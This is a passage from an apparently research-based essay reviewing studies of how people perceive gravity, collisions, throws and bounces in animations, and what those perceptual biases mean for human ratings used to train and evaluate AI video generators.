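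*Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people run anything like a full simulation. Its experiments examined whether people keep track of the objects, preserve the order of events and give consistent probabilities, as such a simulation should.

People fell short in all three experiments. When predicting how a tower of blocks would collapse, they were poor at noticing that the number and shape of the blocks had changed. Other participants watched two balls roll down ramps and steps for two seconds, then predicted which would reach the ground first, and did worse than chance. Random noise alone can't push accuracy below 50%, so these participants must have shared an error. In the third experiment, people judged a ball more likely to be hit by another ball and touch the grass than to touch the grass at all. The first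 outcome can't be more likely, because the second includes it.

Two of these tasks required people to predict events they never saw, which raters don't have to do. The task in which people failed to notice altered blocks is closer to a rater's work, since objects in generated video sometimes change shape or vanish.

In defence of simulation, *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* proposes that people save effort by simulating only the objects they consider relevant. This model closely fits the impossible probabilities people gave. When asked only about the grass, people might leave out the second ball, whereas a question about the collision leads them to include it. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error appeared in some new set-ups but not in others.

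According to this reply, people still know roughly the right laws, but pooled ratings are much less reassuring, since most viewers may leave out the same background objects and miss the same faults. Vicovaro also objects that nobody has explained how the mind decides what to leave out, and that people accept large errors even in objects that are plainly at the centre of attention, such as a thrown ball.

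Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, object to the simulation approach more generally. They argue that it handles many kinds of physical reasoning very inefficiently or not at all, and that people make large systematic errors that it cannot explain. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation with mental shortcuts, because simulation alone does not fully explain what people do in demanding or unfamiliar situations.

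People may also use different kinds of knowledge for different tasks. Vicovaro describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which participants drew the path a pendulum's weight would take after its cord was cut. Many got it wrong, even when they had watched an animation up to the cut. When participants had to position a bucket to catch the weight, their answers largely agreed with physics. Those who did both tasks appeared to use different knowledge for each. Raters do neither task, so these results don't establish how accurate their ratings would be.

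## Which falling motion looks natural to viewers

The best evidence on raters' errors concerns falling objects. Psychologists have asked people to rate how natural simulated falls look, or to choose the more natural of two, which is almost the same task that raters of generated video are given. According to *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025), objects in most models' videos accelerated about as slowly as they would on the Moon (1.6 metres per second squared) or Mars (3.7), compared with 9.81 on Earth. If raters shared a preference for slow falls, their ratings would reinforce this error.

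### Wooden and polystyrene balls

Most people believe that heavy objects fall much faster than light ones. Because of air resistance, they do fall slightly faster. In *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion* (2019), Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini calculate that a wooden ball 6.5 centimetres wide takes 674 milliseconds to fall 2.2 metres, while a polystyrene ball of the same size takes 717 milliseconds, a difference of about one frame of video.

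The researchers tested whether the belief changes how a fall looks. Thirty students, none of whom had studied physics at university, first held a real ball of each material, one weighing 55 grams and the other 5 grams. They then watched life-size images of the balls drop down a wall in a dark room and rated each fall from 0 (completely unnatural) to 100 (completely natural). The balls started 2.2 metres up and left the screen 84 centimetres above the floor, so the students never saw them land.

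Half of the falls accelerated steadily, at 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 or 2.1 times normal gravity. The other half moved at five matching constant speeds, from 2.07 to 4.24 metres per second. The researchers treated 0.9 times normal gravity as correct for both materials, because air resistance slows a real ball a little. Each student saw every combination of material and motion five times, 100 falls in all.

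The ratings depended mainly on whether the speed suited the material. For the polystyrene ball, ratings decreased as speed increased, and the correct fall did not score significantly higher than a fall at half gravity. For the wooden ball, ratings rose steeply between 0.5 and 0.9 times normal gravity and then hardly changed, so a ball falling at more than twice normal gravity looked about as natural as one falling correctly. Averaging did not create this reversal between materials, because 17 of the 30 students showed it in their individual ratings, though the other 13 did not.

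Whether the ball accelerated had much less effect on the ratings. Accelerated falls received a mean rating of 56.35 and constant-speed falls 51.05, even though real dropped objects start from rest and speed up. The students could probably see the difference, because an accelerating ball was moving 41% faster at the bottom of the screen than halfway down its visible path, and earlier experiments had found that people notice an increase of about 25%. Vicovaro and colleagues conclude that viewers attended to how well the ball's speed fitted its material and gave little weight to whether it accelerated.

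The same students took a timing test in which the ball vanished partway down and they pressed a key when they thought it had hit the floor. All of them pressed too late on average, but they expected the wooden ball only 29 milliseconds before the polystyrene one, close to the real difference of 43 milliseconds. The exaggerated effect of weight therefore appeared mainly in the ratings. The researchers suggest that asking whether a motion is "natural" may prompt people to reason from their beliefs about falling. Companies ask raters of generated video much the same question.

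### Letting viewers set the strength of gravity

The 2019 experiment could not show exactly which acceleration looked best, and none of its falls included air resistance. In *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion*, Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues (2021) had 30 students adjust a life-size fall until it looked natural. Gravity started at a tenth of its normal strength in some runs and at two and a half times normal in others. The settings where students stopped gave the lower and upper limits of the range they accepted.

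For a wooden ball, the accelerations that looked natural ranged on average from about 6 to nearly 12 metres per second squared, with a midpoint between 8.6 and 9.0. For polystyrene, they ranged from just under 4 to just under 8, with a midpoint between 5.7 and 5.9. Simulating air resistance barely changed these figures. Earth's gravity was well within the range for wood but above the range for polystyrene, so the average viewer would have called a correct polystyrene fall too fast.

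At least 25 of the 30 students shared this bias, setting the polystyrene ball to fall more slowly than the wooden one. The difference they chose is much larger than air resistance can explain. Real air would make the wooden ball about 7.6% faster on average, but the students' settings without air resistance made it about 23% faster. Over a drop of 1.5 metres, a real polystyrene ball like theirs would land after about 0.57 seconds, while the fall that looked natural would take 0.72 seconds, or three to four frames longer.

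These ranges suggest that such viewers would reject a generated video of a wooden ball falling as if on the Moon or Mars, because both accelerations are well below the range they accepted. But they might accept a ball that accelerates at about 6 metres per second squared, which is still far below Earth's gravity.

The same students later saw pairs of falls, taken from the ends of the ranges they had each accepted as natural, and chose the more natural one. They showed no clear preference for air resistance. In some pairs, the student had adjusted gravity in both falls, but only one fall included air resistance. Students chose the airless version 52% of the time for polystyrene and 50% for wood. In other pairs, an airless fall was compared with one that kept Earth's gravity and in which the student had adjusted only the air density, which left the motion close to correct. Students still chose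 the airless fall 52% of the time for polystyrene and 57% for wood. These even results are less surprising because each student had already accepted both falls, but they show that a direct comparison doesn't necessarily reveal which of two acceptable-looking falls is more accurate.

Students who had studied physics for longer at school did no better, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. This raises some doubt about the value of recruiting raters with a high-school physics background, as Bansal and colleagues did for *VIDEOPHY*.

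In a further experiment, another 30 students imagined a ball falling behind a screen and marked where it would be after a set time. On average they imagined it moving at a constant 0.6 or 0.7 metres per second, about seven times too slow. The first group would have found an animation of these imagined falls far too slow.

### Choosing between two gravities

In *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2025), Intara and Gureckis used a task even closer to preference feedback. People watched two animations of balls dropping onto a ramp and bouncing, then chose the one that looked more natural. The animations differed only in gravity. The next comparison paired the chosen gravity value with a new one drawn at random from nearby values. The number of balls, their starting positions and the angle of the ramp changed from trial to trial so that no single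 visual strategy would work every time.

This procedure produces a chain of chosen values, and the chain gradually reveals the viewer's own sense of gravity. To see why, suppose that each strength of gravity has a weight, f, for how natural it looks to one viewer, and that the viewer chooses between two strengths in proportion to their weights:

P(A preferred to B) = f(A) / (f(A) + f(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score r equal to the logarithm of f. Suppose a viewer finds 10 metres per second squared three times as natural as 5, and the chain can hold only those two values. The viewer then moves the chain to 10 on three out of four trials that start at 5, and back to 5 on one out of four trials that start at 10. The chain settles into spending three-quarters of its time at 10, because moves in the two directions are then equally frequent.

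The same balance holds between every pair of values in a longer list, as long as the procedure proposes a step from A to B as often as a step from B to A. Once the influence of the starting point has faded, the chain visits each strength of gravity in proportion to how natural the viewer finds it. The spread of the chain shows how uncertain the viewer is. The method assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to how natural they find it. Someone who always picked the more natural option would produce too narrow a chain.

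Intara and Gureckis first checked the method on the direction of gravity, which people know well. The chains of 30 people had a median only 0.14 degrees from straight down. The second experiment varied the strength of gravity for another 35 people, with chains starting at 4.3 and 14.9 metres per second squared. Excluding the early trials, the mean was 16.2, the median 14.5 and the standard deviation 8.6, compared with a true value of 9.81.

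People were not choosing at random, since random choices would have let the chains wander with a standard deviation of more than 20. But their sense of gravity was imprecise and centred on falls that were too fast. The mean may exaggerate the error, because an uncertain viewer's chain can drift further towards high gravity values than low ones. Gravity below zero would make the balls rise, which nobody finds natural, but there is no equally obvious limit at the high end. The median is less affected by this asymmetry, and it was still almost 50% too high.

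### The same fall at a different scale

Viewers in that experiment may have had the right gravity and the wrong idea of the ball's size. A video shows distances on a screen, and a viewer has to work out how many metres they represent. Measured in widths of the ball, the distance fallen after time t is

distance in ball widths = g t² / (2D)

where D is the real diameter of the ball. Gravity and diameter appear only as the ratio g/D, so doubling both leaves the picture unchanged. The researchers meant the ball to look about 25 centimetres wide, like a basketball. With gravity at 14.5, it would move across the screen exactly as a 17-centimetre ball does under normal gravity. Someone who took the ball to be two-thirds of its intended size would therefore choose 14.5 while judging gravity perfectly.

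The ambiguity also applies to slow falls. The tennis ball falling at half gravity looks the same as a ball twice as wide falling twice as far in the same time under normal gravity. If nothing else is in the shot, a rater can't tell that the fall is wrong. Kitchen furniture shows the scale, but this helps only if the rater uses it. Comparing two objects in the same shot can avoid the problem. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* compared balls dropped from different heights and found that, in many generated videos, they did not fall the same distance in the same time, as they should at any scale.

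In their third experiment, Intara and Gureckis tried to separate errors about gravity from errors about size. Half of the 40 people they recruited saw a large ball in a gym, and the others saw a small ball on a desk. Both balls were the same size on screen, so the small one should have accelerated nearly three times as fast in pixels. Participants also estimated the ball's real size using a slider beside pictures of familiar sports balls. The researchers used these estimates to adjust the gravity choices of the 29 people they kept. For example, if someone's estimate of the gym ball's size was half the average, the researchers halved that person's gravity values.

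The preference for fast falls persisted after this correction. In the gym, the correct acceleration was 0.51 pixels per frame squared, and the median choice was 1.43. On the desk, the correct value was 1.47 and the median choice was 2.36. People correctly chose faster falls for the smaller ball, but they adjusted by much less than physics requires.

However, the size of the error in the gym is doubtful. The chains began at random values between 0 and 3.46, so the average start was more than three times the correct answer for the gym, and the first experiment had shown that a chain could keep some trace of where it began. The slider may also have failed to capture the size people used when judging the motion. Intara and Gureckis are cautious about the result too, because the range of choices in both scenes included values below the correct one.

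### Life-size scenes

If uncertainty about scale causes much of the error, viewers should do better when a scene makes size obvious. Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* (2018). The display reproduced a furnished laboratory at life size, in three dimensions, with human figures in it, so participants had clear cues to scale. In one experiment, 15 people adjusted the acceleration of a ball rolling down a plane until the motion looked natural for the slope. For a solid ball, the correct acceleration is 5/7 of g sin θ.

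On a slope of 60 degrees, the median choice was about 5.8 metres per second squared, and the correct value was 6.1. On a slope of 39.5 degrees, people chose 4.8 instead of 4.5. They were much less accurate on a gentle slope of 19 degrees, where they chose 3.6 instead of 2.3.

Their answers also depended on what they saw first. On the gentlest slope, people settled on about 3.1 when they began with the correct acceleration and about 4.7 when they began with 6.1. Errors were smaller when another group started from a slope of 40 degrees and judged whether the slope was too steep or too shallow for the ball's motion. They matched the correct motion for a 25-degree slope to a slope of about 30 degrees, and the correct motion for a 55-degree slope to one of about 50. Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that people know roughly how acceleration depends on slope and can use this knowledge when a scene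 has enough cues. Similarly, *The psychophysics of bouncing* found that viewers seem to have realistic expectations about gravity, but how much they rely on them depends on how much visual information they have.

*Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* (La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a ball's motion looked natural under different levels of gravity. A wooden ball rolled down a gentle slope and dropped off the end, and 16 people tried to hit it with a handheld object, then said whether its motion had been natural. With Earth's gravity throughout, they typically said yes 83% of the time, compared with 67% at half gravity and 27% at double gravity. When gravity was normal on the slope and changed only in the air, they said yes 58% of the time if it halved and 42% if it doubled.

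Earth's gravity looked most natural to these viewers. But they accepted half gravity far more readily than double gravity, and half gravity is the kind of error that generators make. They also disagreed much more about half gravity, where the middle half of the results spanned 74 percentage points, compared with 26 at normal gravity.

Swinging at the ball may have helped participants judge whether its motion was natural. They swung too early under half gravity and too late under double gravity, and they were less likely to call a motion natural when their timing was poor. A missed swing would have been a sign that something was wrong with the motion. People who rate videos don't get this feedback, and they usually watch on a flat screen that doesn't show the scene at life size.

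### Why the studies disagree about direction

The life-size experiments found the best results near Earth's gravity, the students in Padua preferred a slow fall for polystyrene, and the online viewers preferred fast falls. The choice of objects explains some of these differences. Viewers probably expect a polystyrene ball to fall slowly, whereas Intara and Gureckis showed sports balls. Vicovaro and colleagues (2021) suggest that people may have accurate expectations for objects of familiar weight, such as sports balls, and use a rule of thumb for unusually light ones. That would explain why participants were accurate with wood, but not why online viewers of sports balls chose gravity 50% too strong, unless those viewers also misjudged the scale.

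The displays also differed. In Padua, people saw a life-size ball that they had just held, so they had little reason to mistake its size, and they judged only the fall. The online animations were much smaller than life and included bounces, which also affect ratings. Vicovaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Twardy and Bingham in which viewers accepted a bouncing ball when gravity gradually increased but not when it gradually decreased. This is the opposite of the tolerance for weak gravity in the interception study. Twardy and Bingham's viewers may have been comparing the heights of successive bounces.

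Scale may also explain why people in Paolo Bozzi's 1958 study thought a pendulum looked most natural when it swung more slowly than a real one would. The period of a pendulum making small swings is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length, so a one-metre pendulum takes 2.0 seconds to swing there and back. If 2.2 seconds looked better, the viewer might be expecting weaker gravity or might be judging the pendulum to be 1.2 metres long. Pittenger (1990), in *Detection of Violations of the Law of Pendulum Motion*, also found that correct motion tended to look a little too fast. Viewers could still detect errors in the period as small as 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but their ratings varied widely.

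*Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* used real footage, which avoids doubts about crude animation, to measure which playback speeds looked natural for scenes such as juggling, tennis and people walking. Viewers accepted a wide range of speeds for most scenes, but a narrower range when the scene contained falling objects or human movement. Apparent gravity scales with the square of playback speed, so footage played at 71% speed shows about half normal gravity. Viewers are more likely to notice this when someone drops a ball than when clouds drift past.

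In these experiments, the value of gravity that viewers preferred varied with the object, the apparent scale, the task and sometimes the first motion shown. A developer therefore can't correct ratings by assuming that people always want gravity to be, say, 20% weaker.

### Weight and acceleration

The effect of apparent weight looks more stable. It appeared in both Padua experiments, whether viewers rated the motion or adjusted it, and with or without air resistance. The evidence is still narrow, because the same researchers ran both experiments with the same two materials. In 1959 Bozzi found something similar for squares sliding down a ramp. A large square looked most natural at a higher speed than a small one did. But large objects appear to move more slowly than small ones at the same speed, so viewers may just have been compensating for that illusion.

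Viewers don't seem to judge an object's weight by how fast it falls. In *Falling and heaviness* (Ujitoko, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023), people used a mouse to lift an object on a screen, let go of it and judged how heavy it was. Objects that stayed in mid-air seemed lighter, but among those that fell, faster ones did not seem significantly heavier. Viewers may therefore be unlikely to excuse a brick that falls too slowly by assuming the brick is light.

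The other recurring error is that viewers only weakly prefer acceleration to constant speed. In Bozzi's ramp experiment, the motion that looked most natural sped up for the first third of the descent and then kept a constant speed, although without friction it should have sped up all the way. In Shanon's 1976 experiment, by contrast, viewers correctly preferred steady acceleration, but they were watching slow-motion footage of real balls, which gave them more time to see it. Viewers of the life-size falls in Padua preferred acceleration by only about five points.

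Perception itself may be partly responsible. In *A visual bias for falling objects*, Phan, Jörges and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a moving ball was speeding up or slowing down. A ball moving downwards needed more acceleration than one moving upwards to look as if its speed was constant. This is hard to reconcile with the noisy-Newton account, because someone who expects gravity to speed up a falling ball should, if anything, see more acceleration than there is. Simpson (2025) describes the effect as a "repulsion" from that expectation.

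Viewers discount a large physical difference. Suppose two balls each drop 1.5 metres in 0.55 seconds, one accelerating correctly and the other moving at constant speed. Halfway through that time, the first has fallen about 38 centimetres and the second 75.

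## Physical errors that viewers do not notice in animation

The students in Padua could probably see when a ball fell at constant speed, yet they rated it almost as natural as one that accelerated. Computer-graphics researchers have mostly asked instead how far a motion can depart from physics before viewers notice. Their results suggest which errors raters of generated video will miss.

Insensitivity to an error doesn't itself reward the error, as a shared bias would, but it allows raters' other preferences to shift the motion away from the correct value. If raters like vivid movement, for example, a generator could earn a higher score by making balls fly faster, with no penalty until the throws began to look wrong. Raters often notice smaller errors in one direction than in the other.

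### How to measure a detection threshold

Kaiser and Proffitt (1987), in *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, measured which faulty collisions viewers would accept, using a staircase method that O'Sullivan and colleagues later followed. The viewer presses a button to judge each clip "natural" or "distorted". One staircase starts with a correct collision, and the software increases the error until the viewer rejects a clip, then decreases it until the viewer accepts one, and so on. A second staircase starts with a glaring error and works down. The software mixes clips from several staircases so that viewers can't guess what is coming. Each staircase stops after eight of these reversals, and the threshold is the average error at the last four. Viewers accept an error of that size about half the time.

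Viewers don't switch abruptly from accepting to rejecting at the threshold. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe the change with a bell-shaped curve, which simplifies to

probability of accepting the motion = 2^(−(x/T)²)

where x is the size of the error and T is the threshold. If T is 50% for a ball that moves too fast, viewers accept a 10% error 97% of the time, a 50% error half the time and a 100% error only 6% of the time.

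Suppose a rater compares the faulty clip with a correct one and guesses if neither looks wrong. The correct clip would win 75 votes in 100 against the 50% error but only about 51 against the 10% error. Such votes would correct large errors but give almost no guidance near the right answer.

These thresholds may not carry over exactly to preference feedback. They depend on how willing people are to call a motion distorted, and a rater comparing two clips side by side might catch a smaller difference. On the other hand, viewers in these experiments were looking for faults, and some knew what kind of fault to expect.

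### Collisions between two balls

Kaiser and Proffitt concluded that their viewers were competent at telling correct collisions from faulty ones, both with friction and in frictionless scenes unlike any on Earth. O'Sullivan and colleagues showed viewers one grey ball striking another at an angle and told them to imagine that the balls were equally heavy and floating in outer space. These viewers accepted errors in direction almost twice as large as Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers did, perhaps because the newer clips showed three-dimensional balls instead of flat discs.

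*Fool Me Twice* (Yeh, Reinman and colleagues, 2009) lists the thresholds from the later experiments, meaning the size of error at which viewers rejected half the clips. Both balls could leave the collision about 40% too slowly or 50% too fast. At 50% too fast, the balls have 2.25 times the kinetic energy they should. The angle between their paths could be about 50 degrees too narrow or 60 degrees too wide.

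Viewers were much stricter about the moment of contact. On average they accepted a delay of only 60 milliseconds before the struck ball moved, which is about a frame and a half of video. If the struck ball moved before the other ball reached it, they accepted a visible gap of about one millimetre between balls four centimetres wide. They accepted far larger gaps when the camera angle hid them.

Viewers evidently preferred a struck ball to fly off at a wider angle, whether that took it higher or lower. Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers were more forgiving when the ball's path was too low than when it was too high, and the researchers suspected that people expected gravity to pull it down. But this apparent bias came from the design of their experiment, in which the moving ball always struck from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues also had it strike from below, viewers became more forgiving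 of paths that were too high.

The asymmetry was larger for spin. By Yeh and colleagues' figures, viewers accepted three times as much added spin as lost spin. Viewers also found this task the hardest, which fits Proffitt and Gilden's argument that people struggle with extended bodies. The test was slightly unfair, because the wrong spin would have been right for an object of a different density, and viewers had to remember that both objects were made of the same material. In earlier experiments, O'Sullivan and Dingliana found that a random spin could often hide a bad collision, and sometimes looked more plausible than the correct response.

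### Throws by people and by ramps

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (2014), Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues examined whether a game studio could reuse one recorded throw for several distances. They recorded a man throwing a tennis ball overarm and underarm to someone five metres away, then used one throw of each kind to animate a virtual character. They changed the ball's release speed but not its release angle. Fifteen viewers watched the ball until it vanished, before landing, and judged whether its flight fitted the throw.

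For the underarm throw, viewers accepted the ball's motion half the time when it was 48% too fast or only 14% too slow. They found it plausible that the same arm movement could send the ball more than ten metres, but not much less than four. The difference was smaller for the overarm throw, with thresholds of 48% for fast balls and 26% for slow ones.

The researchers then replaced the man with a wooden ramp that released the ball at the same speed and angle. Fifteen new viewers showed the opposite pattern. With the ramp that matched the underarm throw, they accepted the ball half the time when it was 39% too slow, while the equivalent threshold for a ball that was too fast fell to 14%. The ball's flight was the same as before, so whether viewers tolerated slow or fast balls more depended on what had launched them.

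Vicovaro and colleagues suspect that viewers of the human throws paid little attention to whether the arm matched the ball. Viewers may instead have judged from their own experience of throwing whether the ball went a believable distance for that kind of throw. Two further experiments support this. Speeding up or slowing down the man's arm to match the ball barely changed the thresholds. When the researchers made the underarm throw 23 degrees steeper, viewers accepted one that travelled only about half the original distance, perhaps because people do throw short, high lobs. Few people have comparable experience with ramps. The researchers suggest that viewers of the ramp animations may have expected gravity to be stronger than it is, so a ball that dropped short looked acceptable.

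These thresholds probably apply only to light objects. In other experiments, people could judge from a thrower's movements alone how far a 600-gram ball or a 2.5-kilogram sandbag had gone. But much of the force on a 60-gram tennis ball comes from the wrist and fingers, which viewers could barely see in the animation.

### Jumps and flips

Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to animations of people jumping. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. O'Sullivan and colleagues found roughly the reverse of the acceleration result for collisions, where viewers were more forgiving of extra speed.

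An error in gravity would show up in a jumper's vertical speed, so raters may be more likely to miss the error when a character floats for too long than when one drifts forward in mid-air. A fair comparison would require errors of equal size.

*Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that people were more sensitive to some errors in more human-like characters. Seeing the character prepare for the jump may have helped viewers notice errors. According to Vicovaro and colleagues, viewers in that experiment also tolerated gravity that was too strong better than gravity that was too weak. This agrees with online viewers' preference for fast falls, but not with the results from people who tried to hit a ball in virtual reality.

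Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin found that people noticed differences between animated movements better on a solid-looking figure than on a stick figure. They showed people pairs of movements and asked if they were the same or different. If this extends to generated video, raters should catch more errors of movement as the pictures improve.

Viewers seem to miss errors in mid-air rotation even when the figure is human. A gymnast in the air has nothing to push against, so the angular momentum of a flip can't change, apart from the effect of air resistance. Tucking in speeds up the rotation only because it brings the body's mass closer to the axis. Vicovaro and colleagues cite experiments by Majkowska and Faloutsos in which viewers failed to notice even significant changes in angular momentum during such movements. Proffitt's viewers made a similar mistake with spinning satellites. Training a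 generator on such viewers' votes would do little to make its somersaults physically correct.

### Crowded scenes and repeated bounces

Most of these experiments showed one or two objects against a plain background. Generated clips usually contain more, and viewers can't attend to everything. O'Sullivan and Dingliana found that people were less likely to detect a faulty collision away from where they were looking or among many similar objects. Even in the two-ball experiments, viewers accepted much larger errors in the path of the striking ball, possibly because they were watching the other one. *Evaluating Visual Perception of Object Motion in Dynamic Environments*, by Duinkharjav, Kang and colleagues, describes how viewers can misjudge the direction of a football in an animated scene, and how a different camera angle or scene design can reduce the error.

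Yeh and colleagues tested how much error could go unnoticed in a busy scene. They simulated a brick building with ten people inside, fired cannonballs at it and drove two cars into the walls. They then added small random errors to the physics software's arithmetic. With errors of up to 0.1% in each calculation, the scene still looked believable, although the largest error in an object's speed was more than 15 times the correct speed. The thresholds for two balls would have flagged this scene as faulty, along with one in which the software had solved the same equations in a different but equally correct order.

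This doesn't show that people overlook enormous errors, because percentages grow very large when a brick is barely moving, and many of the errors lasted only a frame or two. The researchers also judged believability by watching the scenes themselves, a test they call "highly subjective", and recommended experiments with other viewers. When they added larger errors, they clearly saw faults such as bricks moving on their own and human figures flying apart.

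Viewers can catch an error in a bouncing ball's motion at each bounce. The coefficient of restitution is the ball's speed just after a bounce divided by its speed just before. For a real ball on a fixed floor it is below 1, because the ball loses energy. If it were 1.1, each bounce would reach 1.21 times the previous height, and the third would reach 1.77 times the original drop height.

In *The psychophysics of bouncing*, people sorted simple animations into physical bounces, self-propelled movement and other events. A coefficient of restitution above 1, which means the ball rebounds faster than it lands, was a crucial sign of self-propelled movement when the ball bounced three times, but not when it bounced once. A rater might therefore accept a short clip of a ball that gains energy and reject a longer clip of the same ball. Viewers in these experiments also preferred gravity weaker than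 Earth's, which is a bias and not just a failure to notice errors.

### How tolerance can push a model in one direction

Tolerating one kind of error more than another can act like a bias, even if viewers never prefer a wrong motion to a correct one. Suppose a generator produces only two kinds of underarm throw, one 20% too slow and the other 20% too fast, in equal numbers. With the average threshold and steepness from the throwing experiment, viewers would accept about 32% of the slow throws and 97% of the fast ones. If a rater compares a slow throw with a fast one, picks whichever looks acceptable, and guesses when both or neither do, they will pick the fast throw about 83% of the time.

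Under the ideal reinforcement-learning solution with β equal to 1, the generator would then produce nearly five fast throws for every slow one. The average release speed, initially correct, would become 13% too high. By the same reasoning, the average speed would be too low if a ramp launched the ball.

Correct throws would limit this effect. Viewers accept most of them, so a generator that often gets the throw right would also learn to produce more correct throws and fewer slow ones. The effect is greatest when most of the clips that raters see show incorrect throws.

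Each threshold in this table is the size of error that viewers accepted about half the time. Where the table gives no threshold, the experiments support only a comparison between types of error.

| Event | Easier to notice | Easier to miss | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after a collision | Too slow | Too fast | 40% too slow, 50% too fast | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| Angle between paths after a collision | Too narrow | Too wide | About 50° too narrow, 60° too wide | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
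| Moment of contact | Visible gap, delay | Gap hidden by the camera angle | 1 mm visible gap, 60 ms delay | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| Underarm throw by a person | Ball too slow | Ball too fast | 14% too slow, 48% too fast | Vicovaro and colleagues |
| Overarm throw by a person | Ball too slow | Ball too fast | 26% too slow, 48% too fast | Vicovaro and colleagues |
| Same release as the underarm throw, from a ramp | Ball too fast | Ball too slow | 39% too slow, 14% too fast | Vicovaro and colleagues |
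| Human jump | Horizontal errors, added acceleration | Vertical errors, added deceleration | – | Reitsma and Pollard |
| Bounce that gains energy | Over three bounces | Over one bounce | – | *The psychophysics of bouncing* |

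## What studies of people rating generated video show

The thresholds in the table come from simple animations in which researchers changed one thing at a time. In a generated clip, a ball that lands six frames late may also change colour or pass through a tabletop. A rater who sees it pass through the tabletop has little reason to think about its timing. Studies of people rating generated video show how common gross errors are and how well viewers notice them. They are less informative about subtle errors, because most of the studies lack a record of the correct motion to compare the ratings with.

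### Ordinary viewers and obvious faults

For *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well untrained people notice physical faults. They started with real videos of physical events, some filmed from an onlooker's position and others from the viewpoint of a person working in a kitchen. Five generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, produced their own versions of each video from its first frame and a caption. The researchers sampled 1,500 of the source videos and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions had clear physical glitches.

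Sixteen viewers watched equal numbers of real and generated clips in random order and marked each one realistic or unrealistic. They were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of an event. The researchers removed the first 20 frames of every clip and trimmed the generated ones, so that viewers couldn't recognise the generated clips by their length or an awkward start. The viewers made more than 12,000 judgements in total.

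Zhang and colleagues summarise the results with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of real clips called realistic − share of generated clips called realistic

If viewers accept 90% of the real clips and 60% of the generated ones, J is 30%. J is about zero for someone who guesses and 100% for someone who never makes a mistake. When half of the clips are real, the share of correct answers is (1 + J) / 2, so a J of 30% means 65% of answers were correct.

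| | Third-person clips | First-person clips |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers, J | 24.9–37.1% | 48.4–61.8% |
| Untrained viewers, correct answers | 62–69% | 74–81% |
| Best AI judge, J | 19.1% | 9.8% |
| Best AI judge, correct answers | 60% | 55% |

The table gives ranges because the viewers' results varied from one generator to another. The AI figures are the best that any of ten models achieved. Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the ten, missed the faults in more than 74% of the third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones. Giving AI judges more frames or more time to reason made little difference.

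Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people "reliably detect" physical inconsistencies. That description fits the first-person results but is generous for the third-person results, where at least 31% of the answers were wrong even though the researchers had chosen clips with clear faults. If the viewers accepted 90% of the real third-person clips, they must have accepted between 53% and 65% of the faulty ones. They would presumably have missed a larger share of subtle faults.

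Viewers can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct physics by calling real footage unrealistic. How often they do this is the most direct measure available of that error, but J alone doesn't determine it. A J of 25% could come from viewers who accept 95% of real clips and 70% of generated ones, or from viewers who accept 75% and 50% and so reject a quarter of the real clips. But J can't be larger than the share of real clips that viewers accept. For the generator with a J of 61.8%, viewers therefore rejected at most 38.2% of the real first-person clips. The third-person results allow a rejection rate as high as 62.9%, which is too loose a limit to be much use.

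Even with an exact rejection rate, the researchers could not tell noise from shared bias without checking whether most viewers rejected the same real clips.

Viewers may also have rejected generated clips for reasons unrelated to physics. When Reka announced *PhysicalRealismBench*, a test for AI judges, it objected that comparing real with generated clips confuses "is this generated?" with "does it have a glitch?". Reka was criticising how Zhang and colleagues tested AI judges, but the objection applies equally to their human viewers. Someone who recognises the look of generated video might call a clip unrealistic without noticing anything wrong with the motion, and J would then overstate how well people detect bad physics.

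*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answer the first of these questions explicitly. Each participant watches ten real clips of physical events and ten clips, generated by Veo 3.1, of other events, then says which are real. Participants could judge by lighting or texture, so a correct answer is not evidence that they noticed a physical error.

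Reka avoids the confusion by rendering each scene twice in a physics simulator, once correctly and once with a single violation, such as an object that vanishes or starts moving without a cause. The two videos in each of the 250 pairs otherwise look the same. Reka tested only AI judges on them, but they would also make a good test for people, especially if some pairs showed a ball falling at half gravity. Reka says any human would catch the violations immediately, which is plausible for vanishing objects, but it has not tested this.

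Sensitivity also depends on what is happening in the clip. Zhang and colleagues' viewers separated real from generated third-person clips best when solid objects moved or changed shape, and less well when the clips showed optical or thermal effects. J also rose as the action became faster, for all three generators they examined this way. Either viewers notice errors more easily in fast action, or generators make worse errors there. We can't tell from J which is true, because nobody measured the size of the errors independently.

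### How far gross faults hide subtle ones

Zhang and colleagues had the expert annotators already described identify what was wrong with the clips. They recruited 90 annotators, gave each six training sessions, and promoted the best 38 to review the others' work. The experts annotated almost 11,000 generated clips and found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Kling 2.5 had the lowest rate of faulty third-person clips, at 73.8%. The average severity was above 3 on a scale from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (clearly impossible).

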